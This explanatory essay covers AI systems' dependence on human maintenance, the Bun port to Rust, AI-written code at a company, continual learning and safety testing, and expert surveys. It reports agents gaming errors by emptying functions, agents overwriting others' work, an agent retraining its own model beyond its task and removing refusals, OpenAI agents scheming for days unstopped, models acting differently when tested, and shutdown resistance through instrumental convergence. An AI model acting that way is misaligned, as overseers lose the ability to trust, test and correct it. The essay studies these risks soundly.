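Agents did much better in a project where they had an exact target. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, and Anthropic builds Claude Code on it. Until 2026 it was written mostly in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to specify when the program should release memory. Bun is so complicated that they often got this wrong, which caused crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many such errors before the program can run. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days.

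Sumner, who created Bun, spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At peak, 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

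The agents had to fix about 16,000 errors before the program would build. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. The new version eventually passed the whole test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

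He has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. But outsiders can check part of the account. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, which convinced him that Anthropic was already shipping the new version.

This is one of the clearest cases so far of AI systems repairing software that they themselves run on. The repair also fixed a memory leak, a form of what Parnas called "kidney failure". When the old version of Bun ran the same packaging job 2,000 times, its memory use rose to 6,745 megabytes, while the new version's levelled off at about 609 megabytes.

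The AI systems had human help with this work. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents interfered with one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, some agents got rid of errors by emptying the functions that contained them. The tests might have exposed the empty functions eventually, but it was a person who changed the procedure.

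The agents also had an unusually good definition of success, because a working version of Bun already existed, along with tests that make more than a million checks. Nobody had to decide what the program should do. In Lehman's terms, the port was close to a fully specified problem, whereas the hard part of maintenance is keeping up with a changing world. The agents also kept Bun's original design, so the port does not show that they could have found a better one. Even with these advantages, the port introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed and the team has since corrected.

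Still, cheap rewriting weakens one part of the maintenance argument. Hanson thinks that old software eventually needs a new design and that people usually have to rewrite it from scratch. This used to be so expensive that owners put it off for years. If agents can replace half a million lines in under two weeks, they don't need to keep the same code tidy forever. But they do need some way of knowing that the replacement works, which the agents in SlopCodeBench lacked because they never saw the tests.

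### A company where AI writes most of the code

One successful project could be an exception, so records from ordinary work are useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

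By the end of that time, the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI, and the average active developer produced 44 a month instead of 21. The changes also became larger, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so conditions there were more favourable to the tools than at most companies.

Reviewers did not reject many more changes, and developers did not revert many more (undo them after merging). One would expect an increase in one or the other if AI were filling the company's programs with faults. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, but those from AI were merged as often as the rest after adjusting for author, month and size. The share of changes that were reverts did not rise. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, its author was no more likely to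 submit a correction than a new feature.

These figures are more impressive because people were checking less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People wrote comments on 21 percent, down from 39. But weaker checking also makes the merge rate less informative, since a reviewer who approves everything will produce a high merge rate. He and colleagues add that counting reversals leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and that neither measure covers how easy the code will be to maintain. Much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended, and the problems that Lehman and Parnas described can take years to appear.

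The gains were also smaller in older projects, where maintenance is hardest. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022. The estimate for older projects was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

### How often people step in

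The company's developers still chose the work and started the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much help agents need after that. OpenAI sorted the tasks its researchers requested by how long each would have taken a person, and used an AI classifier to judge which ones succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

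Researchers may interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds rather than because it needs help, so the share of tasks that would have failed without help could be lower than this figure. But the figure leaves out tasks that failed anyway.

The chance that a system will need help grows with the number of tasks it does. If it can finish half of its day-long tasks without help, and the tasks are independent, its chance of finishing ten in a row unaided is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This matters if every task has to succeed the first time, but much less if the system can detect a failed repair and try again, as the agents working on Bun did thousands of times.

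OpenAI also reports a change that bears more directly on upkeep. Several of its teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments would not run, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Staff told the company that coding agents are very good at tracing faults in its research systems. Agents seem to have taken over much of this debugging, which AI development depends on, although people still set the priorities and judge the results.

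For software, the fourth premise of the maintenance argument, as stated, is no longer true. AI systems can make many of the repairs that programs need, including some that would have taken a team months. A narrower claim still fits the evidence well: AI systems have not maintained a large, changing program for years without people.

### Copies instead of repairs

A program can also last by making copies of itself faster than they fail, as Conficker did. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some of the skills an AI model would need to do this. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded at less than 5 percent of the tests in a set of 11 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded at more than 60 percent.

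AISI nevertheless considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified and each covers one skill, whereas a real attempt would require completing many steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best on the early stages and struggled with the later ones, including keeping access to a computer, which is the part most like maintenance.

These results are more than a year old and predate the models in the July 2026 incidents, so they are better evidence of a trend than of what current systems can do. Even a model that succeeded completely would not be self-sufficient, because it would still depend on the owners of the computers it spread to, as Conficker did.

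### Hardware and electricity

An AI system cannot replace a failed disk through programming skill alone. The political economist Blair Fix makes this argument, pointing out that machines decay unless someone takes care of them.

An AI system without people would need working power stations long before it needed a chip factory. Suppose that a tenth of the working chips in a data centre failed every year and nobody replaced them. About a third would still work after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the system might go on running more slowly. But if the electricity supply failed, everything would stop as soon as the backup ran out.

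In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will need people to maintain its software and hardware. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years.

In January 2026 Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that have enough physical infrastructure, such as mines, factories and robots, to keep increasing their numbers without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could repair what broke, run the power stations, dig up quartz, and turn it into chips for new machines. An AI that only survived for a few decades on existing equipment would not meet the definition.

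She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

Part of the disagreement is about robots' bodies. Companies already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main reason is poor control software, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more capable. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially the hands. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. But he concedes that people could redesign equipment with larger knobs so clumsy robots could use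 it.

He is more worried about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and break after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose delivery robots worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown, but the robots are still uncommon. He could not say exactly why, but guessed that engineering work, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin profits all contributed.

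Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cantrill's stories about wrong documentation support this point. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on exactly this knowledge, because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at unfamiliar work, so that it could read the available material, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

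Cotra's reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of other products they rely on. A company has less reason to pay to automate the manufacture of an obscure valve. She expects general-purpose robots to cover such cases, much as language models learned to write both essays and code from the same broad training. The central uncertainty in her forecast is whether broad training will produce physical skills in the same way.

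### How many robots would be enough

The number of robots needed could by itself delay self-sufficiency, even if somebody built an excellent robot tomorrow. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots, while Cotra speaks of millions of robots.

A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters. Assume that factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double their output every year. If no robot ever wears out, the total after *n* years is

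10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

If every robot lasts only a week, by contrast, the number working at any time is about 1/52 of that year's output, or 10,000 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ / 52.

| Working robots needed | Year reached if robots never wear out | Year reached if each lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 | 14 |
| 10 million | 10 | 17 |
| 100 million | 14 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 24 |

At this rate of growth, Cotra's ten years would be just enough to reach 10 million durable robots, but not the 100 million Lee has in mind, or 10 million that keep breaking. Faster growth would bring all the dates forward. Nobody knows whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

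Cotra also thinks very capable AI might take a route to which these numbers don't apply, by designing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but expects it would take decades to develop. Such machines have no production record to extrapolate from, so this part of the disagreement rests mostly on how quickly each of them believes a superhuman intelligence could invent new technology.

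### People working under an AI's direction

An AI that lacked good robots might use people for physical work instead. Cotra describes a weaker milestone at which people without special training wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI with the necessary expertise tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

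Cotra and Lee differ on how many workers it would take. Cotra thinks that a mostly automated economy might need only thousands of people for the leftover tasks. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because those tasks are spread all over the world. If a robot can do 99 percent of the work in a Chilean mine, somebody still has to be in Chile for the other 1 percent, and the same is true of forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people, but she calls for somebody to trace the whole chain of production and count them.

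### What each kind of dependence rules out

Lasting independence here means that a system keeps running for years even though nobody responsible for it wants it to. Such a system may still use human labour, as Conficker did, but an AI that outlived humanity could not. The table below applies this distinction to the kinds of help AI systems now need.

| What the system still needs from people | Outliving humanity | Lasting independence | Harm within days |
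|---|---|---|---|
| Help with its software | Ruled out | Unlikely, unless copying can make up for poor repairs | Possible |
| Electricity and replacement parts | Ruled out | Possible if suppliers do not know what they are supporting, or do not mind | Possible |
| Workers who follow its directions | Ruled out | Possible if it can pay, deceive or threaten enough of them | Possible |

So long as AI needs any of these things to survive, it cannot permanently replace humanity. This is the maintenance argument's strongest conclusion, and it holds today on either forecast. Cotra goes further and says that AI seems to need self-sufficiency to cause full human extinction. That is plausible for an AI whose goals require it to survive, but a system that misjudges what it depends on, or takes no account of its own future, could do fatal damage to humanity and then stop working.

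AI systems' need for electricity also gives people less control over them than it may seem to. Power station workers supply a whole region, including its hospitals and homes, and cannot cut power to one program unless somebody knows where it is running. The owner of the data centre could switch the program off, but only after recognising it among thousands of customers' programs. In the July attack, OpenAI owned the computers and had the authority to stop the agents, but the agents continued for days before anyone there stopped them.

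The danger can grow even while AI systems still depend on people. If the systems need tens of millions of workers, those workers could stop them by refusing to cooperate, provided enough of them knew and agreed. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of volunteers or people acting under threat might be enough to keep the systems running.

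## What learning after deployment would change for safety

Developers and governments judge a model's safety by testing one fixed version of it. If the model updated its weights while in use, it would no longer be the version they tested. People who treat learning as a threshold are therefore right that it would change something important, even though an agent with fixed weights can attack a company and an AI system that learns would still need electricity.

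### Testing one version

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay by the AI researcher Fazl Barez, describes current practice as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Suppose a developer trains a model, stops changing its weights and gives a government institute access to it. Experts try to get the model to help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon, and the institute reports what they find. The developer then releases the model. Someone who uses it three months later can rely on the report only because the model still has the weights that the institute tested.

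Because companies change a model's weights only between releases, they can test each new version before the public uses it. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this practice assumes a model behaves the same way over time and for every user. These assumptions let developers treat a limited set of test results as evidence about millions of conversations. Monitoring after release often relies on them too. For example, a program that looks for warning signs in a model's written reasoning is calibrated on the version developers release, so it could miss a new kind of misbehaviour that the model learns later.

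Current products already do not fully fit these assumptions, because stored memories can change how a model answers and the model behind a product name can change. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), an article on how quickly companies retire their models, Anthropic's pinned model names always refer to the same frozen version, while OpenAI can replace the model behind names such as Sol. In both cases, the company still decides when the weights change and can run its tests first.

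### A coding assistant after six months

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malicious software, has only a limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Once it is in use, its weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

Some of CodeBot's users are security researchers, who have legitimate reasons to discuss vulnerabilities. CodeBot learns from them and becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities, although nobody intended this. Other users object when it refuses a request, and explain that they need the code to test their own company's defences. Most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot's updates favour whatever satisfies users, it gradually learns to comply when they object. Any criminals who tell the same story reinforce this, because complying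 satisfies them too. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and become more cautious with testers than with everyone else.

After six months of learning, CodeBot is no longer the model its report describes, even if nobody attacked it or made a mistake in the original tests. Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of a model's training. This precaution could also become much less effective, because the model could learn that material after deployment.

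Barez distinguishes learning that changes a model's weights from memory features. If a stored document causes harm, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. A company could restore the weights from before the problem, but it would lose everything useful the model had learned since. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, therefore keeps recent facts and users' preferences in outside memory. It updates weights only for stable patterns and uses regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

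Testing every new version would take a lot of computing power if each user had their own. If a million users each had a version that updated every night, and a full set of tests took one computer an hour, testing them all daily would need about 42,000 computers running around the clock. Barez adds that a model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

### Failures observed and failures inferred

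CodeBot is a thought experiment. For real systems, Pacchiardi and colleagues list five undesirable changes and report two of them in current models that adapt during a session. They consider all five plausible in systems with stored memory or changing weights, mostly because similar changes occur when developers deliberately train a model further.

| Change | Observed during a session? | Evidence from developers' training |
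|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour weakens | Yes, which lets users get around safeguards | Further training can weaken refusals |
| Training one tendency alters another | Inferred | Rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often |
| One ability grows at the expense of others | Inferred | Models trained for one field lose abilities in others |
| Improving one ability improves an unrelated one | Inferred | Computer code in the training data improved reasoning in ordinary language |
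| Abilities decline | Yes, when sessions become very long | Some further training weakened reasoning about the text supplied |

The goblins were harmless, but Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave much more broadly. The fourth change is usually welcome, but it can make a system dangerous in a field where nobody thought to test it.

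*SafeAnchor* (2026) measured how safety behaviour weakens over repeated training. The experiment adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old and fairly small model from Meta, to three specialised fields, one after another. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6, with each drop larger than the one before. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier findings that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

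But *SafeAnchor* also presents a method that protects the parts of the model most important for safety. With this method, the model kept a score of 85.2 and did almost as well in the new fields as with ordinary training. So continued training does not have to destroy safety behaviour. It is less clear whether the method would work over thousands of small updates, when users supply the data and some of them try to defeat it.

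### Testing paths of behaviour

Since nobody can test every version, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the paths a system's behaviour can take. They describe behaviour at any moment by a profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do. Testers would first find out which profiles the system can reach, and how easily, then try to predict which ones a particular copy is likely to develop.

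Testers would do the first part in a sandbox, a simulated environment where copies of the system live through many sessions before release. For example, they could put copies of a tutoring program through a simulated school year. Some copies would meet pupils who want to learn, others pupils who only want answers, and a few an attacker who hides a dangerous project in a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions. At regular intervals, the testers would switch off learning in each copy and then test that copy. With learning off, the program can't learn from the tests how to pass them, although it might still recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

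The records would then provide training data for a monitor, a program that predicts a system's future profile from its current state and likely inputs. If the monitor predicted that a pupil's tutor would soon start writing whole essays on request, the company could intervene before it did.

Small differences between copies could make such predictions impossible. In a chaotic system like the weather, the difference between two almost identical states grows exponentially, on average. If it starts at *d*₀, then after *t* weeks

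difference = *d*₀ × e^(λ*t*)

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures the rate of growth. Suppose the difference doubles every week, and a forecast becomes useless once its error is a thousand times its original size. The forecast lasts about ten weeks, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would buy only another ten weeks. Nobody has established whether learning AI systems behave like this, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible.

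A system may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and seldom leaves. Every tutor in the sandbox might become patient and honest, while a rare sequence of lessons that nobody simulated would produce a different pattern. Sandbox tests can therefore reveal a bad pattern but cannot prove that there is none, however many tutors turn out well.

Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that developers can design around these problems. They suggest update rules that make different histories converge, limits on how much experience a system accumulates, and automatic switches that pause or reverse its learning when predictions become unreliable. They accept that there may be no general-purpose learning system that can avoid chaos and multiple attractors, but say that only experiments can settle this. If no such system can avoid them, limits on learning will matter more than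 forecasts.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider four objections to the need for a new approach. First, filters on a model's outputs might be enough, but they reply that a filter may miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. Second, users already build countless different agents around each model, so thorough testing before release may be impossible anyway. They regard this as part of the same problem, since many of those agents learn within a session. Third, developers already explore a model's possible behaviour by retraining or attacking it before release, but this ignores what each copy experiences later. Fourth, researchers have long tested simpler learning systems after every lesson. That works when a system learns a few well-defined tasks, but not when it can do almost anything and learns separately from each user.

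These replies are good reasons to study behaviour over time, but they do not show that forecasts would work. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's memory features, where mistakes are easier to correct.

### Three ways that goals could change

A system can become worse at refusing requests without acquiring new goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the 2026 series "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents" on the discussion site LessWrong, describes three ways continual learning could also change a system's goals.

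One route is through experience that developers haven't selected. During training, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but after release the agent learns from whatever job it has. The post compares this with people at work: someone whose employer rewards billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulating others. An agent rewarded for sales could change in the same way. This is the best supported of the three routes, because OpenAI found that its research model became more likely to cheat after training rewarded it for cheating, even though the company controlled the training.

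Reflection could also change an agent's values. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process of coming to see one's old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, a person might start with ordinary moral beliefs, decide that they share a concern for welfare, and become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising it. This could lead the person to be kind to animals or, in an extreme case, to plan to end suffering by killing everyone.

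An agent might reflect like this when it has to choose between being helpful and being harmless, or when nobody knows what people would want in its situation. Anthropic also encourages its Claude models to reflect on their values, hoping that the models will come to endorse those values. An agent with lasting memory could keep its conclusions and build on them.

This route is much more speculative. An agent often has to ask whether an intermediate step is worth taking, but can do so without questioning the purpose of the whole task. The post acknowledges that other researchers disagree about how far such questioning would go, and its main examples are human philosophers.

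The remaining route is spread between copies. If many copies share a memory or the same weight updates, a goal that one acquires can reach the others. Alex Mallen, another writer on AI safety, argues that some goals would spread more easily than others. An agent that only wants to finish a spreadsheet has no reason to pass its values on to later copies, but an agent that wants long-term influence does, so the values that spread best might be the most dangerous.

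AI agents already pass useful knowledge to each other through text. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an experiment with agents that keep notes, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it could read notes built up by Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different company. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose by 6.6 points when it could read Mistral Large's notes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also spread a false belief through messages. Neither case involved lasting new values, but both show that text can pass beliefs between agents.

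According to the LessWrong post, all these risks are much worse if updates can make a system arbitrarily different from the version its developers tested, and if people cannot read what it has learned. The post generally favours memory in plain text, but an agent can copy a file describing its personality more easily than it can steal a model's weights.

Lasting memory could also make AI safer. People could read an agent's notes to find out what it had learned, and an agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, provided it was honest. If an agent misbehaved in a situation its developers had not foreseen, the developers could retrain it quickly. But according to the post, methods that teach an agent new skills during use may not be equally good at teaching it to behave well.

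### How far weight updating has come

Learning through weights is difficult because one weight helps with many tasks. Suppose a tiny memory consists of a single weight, *w*, which starts at 0. A lesson requires it to produce the number 10, and each time the lesson appears, the memory corrects half of its error:

new *w* = *w* + 0.5 × (10 − *w*)

After three repetitions, *w* is 8.75. Suppose another task then needs the same weight to be 0. A single lesson on that task halves *w* to about 4.4, erasing half of what the memory had stored. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Large networks have far more room to store lessons separately, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on this research, reports that they have the same problem.

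Titans, a design from Google Research, adds a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay fixed. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that the memory learns to associate one piece of information with another. When its prediction for a new input is wrong, it changes its own weights to reduce the error. In an example with a single weight, *w*, the first presentation of a lesson changes *w* by 5 and the third by only 1.25, because the error has shrunk. Titans also lets old associations fade, and it learns during training what to store and what to forget.

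Google's later Nested Learning research divides more of the network into parts that update often to pick up new information and parts that update less often to preserve older knowledge. In one experiment, a model had to learn two languages with few written sources, Manchu and then Kalamang. With a standard method, the model largely lost Manchu after learning Kalamang. A version with three speeds of updating remembered both almost as well as if it had studied each alone.

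These were small experiments. The largest model built entirely on the new design, called Hope, had 1.3 billion weights, while Transformer cites an estimate of about a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, who led the work, also doubted that it was enough. Such systems would also be expensive to run. A company now saves money by processing many users' requests together, which it can do because the users share the same weights. It would lose much of that saving if every user had different weights.

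Other researchers have tried more frequent updates to ordinary language models. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that collects an agent's experience during use, trains the model on it in the background, and loads the new weights into the running service.

As of November 2026, no laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from everyday use. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, found none in December 2025. He notes that Cursor updates its Tab model, a coding tool, several times a day, which shows that very frequent updates are possible in a narrow product. In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* still described agents as built on models with fixed weights. According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from August, all current continual learning happens in text files and the programs around models, and nightly weight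 updates are a hope for the future. In October, Meta advertised that its new Muse Wonder could carry information across "days, weeks, months", according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). That describes lasting memory, which does not require changing the weights.

Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting deployed models update their weights. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, explains that customers trust a model partly because they expect it to work today if it worked yesterday. Longer sessions may also make weight updates unnecessary for many jobs, a possibility Amodei raised and *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* discusses. But *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a study from November, found that reinforcement learning can improve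 how agents use stored experience. It recommends studying memory and weight updates together, so companies may not have to choose between them.

### Rules for a model that keeps changing

Many AI rules also assume that a model is a finished product. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. Both apply some of their rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, as a rough way to identify the most capable ones. If a smaller model could gain dangerous abilities in use, the computing power used in its original training would be a poor guide to whether it needed regulation. A model might also pass an audit before release and then learn something dangerous while working in a university laboratory.

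Legal responsibility would also become harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer who takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in a model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent who uses it for months unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but could hardly have recognised the risk, and the developer, who knows far more about such risks, no longer controls how the model changes.

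The companies that know most about models now also control them, so they are the obvious ones to regulate. If models kept learning after deployment, some of that control would move to people who know much less. This would weaken both rules about developers' conduct and rules about particular models, because a model could change in important ways after its developer had met every requirement.

Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, which could threaten users' privacy, and for rules on how developers allow their models to change. Barez makes more specific suggestions, though he considers none of them fully developed. Regulators could require a new test whenever a model differs too much from the version that passed. Developers could keep records of what a model learns, or separate the parts that control safety from the parts that learn.

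Limits on how much a model may change would be hard to write, because the size of a change in the weights might not predict its effect on behaviour. Barez hopes researchers will learn to check directly whether the mechanisms that make a model refuse dangerous requests are still intact, but current methods for studying those mechanisms mostly depend on the model staying the same.

### Whether learning creates autonomy

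People make a system autonomous, in the operational sense, when they give it tools and stop checking each step. Learning alone does not let a system act without approval.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that was given a routine software-maintenance task. Without being told to train a model, the agent retrained and replaced the one that powered both the application and future copies of itself. The agent started this training on its own, so its autonomous action came before the learning. Irregular also found that training of this kind can remove a model's learned refusals. These were controlled tests, so they do not show how often this would happen elsewhere. But the agent could change the weights only because it already had access to them, training tools and a way to install the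 result. A developer can remove that access without first establishing whether the agent counts as a learner.

Learning increases autonomy in Russell and Norvig's experience-based sense. It might also lead to goal autonomy if an agent revised its purposes through reflection and kept the changes, though there is little evidence of that so far. The better-supported danger is that a system that can already act would gradually stop behaving as it did in its tests, while the people relying on those tests continued to trust it.

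## Do definitions of AI change judgements of its risk?

Calling a coding agent "automation" rather than an "autonomous agent" doesn't change what it does, but it may change how carefully its owner checks its work and what rules a government writes for it. People can misjudge its risk because a word changes meaning partway through an argument, or because of the impression the agent's name gives them.

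### Arguments that change the meaning of "autonomous"

In its shortest form, the reassuring argument from automation is:

1. AI is automation.
2. Automation is not autonomous.
3. What is not autonomous will not act dangerously on its own.
4. Therefore, AI will not act dangerously on its own.

Each step sounds reasonable, but no single meaning of "autonomous" makes both step 2 and step 3 true.

| Meaning of "autonomous" | Step 2 | Step 3 |
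|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | False: a garden sprinkler is automation and needs no approval | Nearly true by definition |
| Behaving according to one's own experience | Doubtful: Samuel's checkers program was automation, but it learned | False: a landmine learns nothing |
| Setting one's own goals | Plausible: no payroll program chose to do payroll | False: a landmine has no goals |
| Running without human labour | True so far | False: an agent can delete a database in minutes |

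Most people who find the argument convincing are probably thinking of goals at step 2 and approval at step 3. The argument would be valid with the added premise that a machine acts dangerously without approval only if it sets its own goals. But the landmine is a counterexample to that premise, and so are the agents that attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score.

A better version does not use the word at all:

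1. AI systems pursue only goals that people have given them.
2. If nobody wants such a system to do harm, it can do harm only by misunderstanding its goal or choosing bad means.
3. People will notice and correct these mistakes before they cause serious damage.
4. Therefore, AI systems will not cause serious damage unless somebody wants them to.

The argument now depends on step 3, which is true of some systems and not others. It is very likely true of a program that recommends films. It was not true of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which spent days on their scheme before anyone stopped them. A defender could answer that companies have improved their monitoring since then. That would be relevant to whether step 3 is true, but the definition of automation would not be.

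The opposite mistake is to infer that an agent has its own goals because it worked all night without approval. The sprinkler is again a counterexample. People who worry about AI have a better argument based on instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Suppose an owner tells an agent to keep a website online for a month. The agent cannot do that if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently good planner might try to prevent this, even though its only goal is the one its owner gave it.

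This argument supports a more modest conclusion, that an agent may resist being switched off if it plans well enough, has the means, and has not learned in training to accept it. Samuel allowed that a machine could have subsidiary intentions derived from its programmer's, and staying switched on could be one of them. Someone can therefore agree with him that machines have no will and still expect that some might resist being switched off.

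### What AI experts believe

The existential risk from AI is the risk that it will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People in the field informally call the probability of this "p(doom)". In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, about a tenth of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field did the survey.

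Field asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of these, slightly shortened, are most relevant here:

| Statement | Agree | Mean: safety researchers | Mean: academics | Mean: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
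| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the top three statements tended to agree with the others. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements also went together, in a cluster he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People with the tool view were less familiar with ideas from AI safety and wanted AGI sooner.

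These clusters are fairly loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. People from industry leaned towards agreeing both that AIs will have no drives of their own and that AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is odd if these beliefs belong to opposite camps. They were also more inclined than academics to regard AI as a tool, but slightly less confident that people can always turn it off.

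Industry and safety researchers were 2 points apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but less than 1 point apart on whether AIs will be tools. This suggests that something besides the tool question divides them on risk. However, the safety researchers' averages are very uncertain. All nine are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people.

The survey is also limited in a more basic way as evidence about definitions, because Field gave everyone the same definition of AGI (systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) and none of his nine statements is about what "AI" or "autonomous" means. His tool view also includes the belief that the risks are overstated, so people who hold it are unsurprisingly less worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and associates the tool camp with a low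 p(doom) and the agent camp with a high one, though Field asked people for their agreement with statements, not for probabilities.

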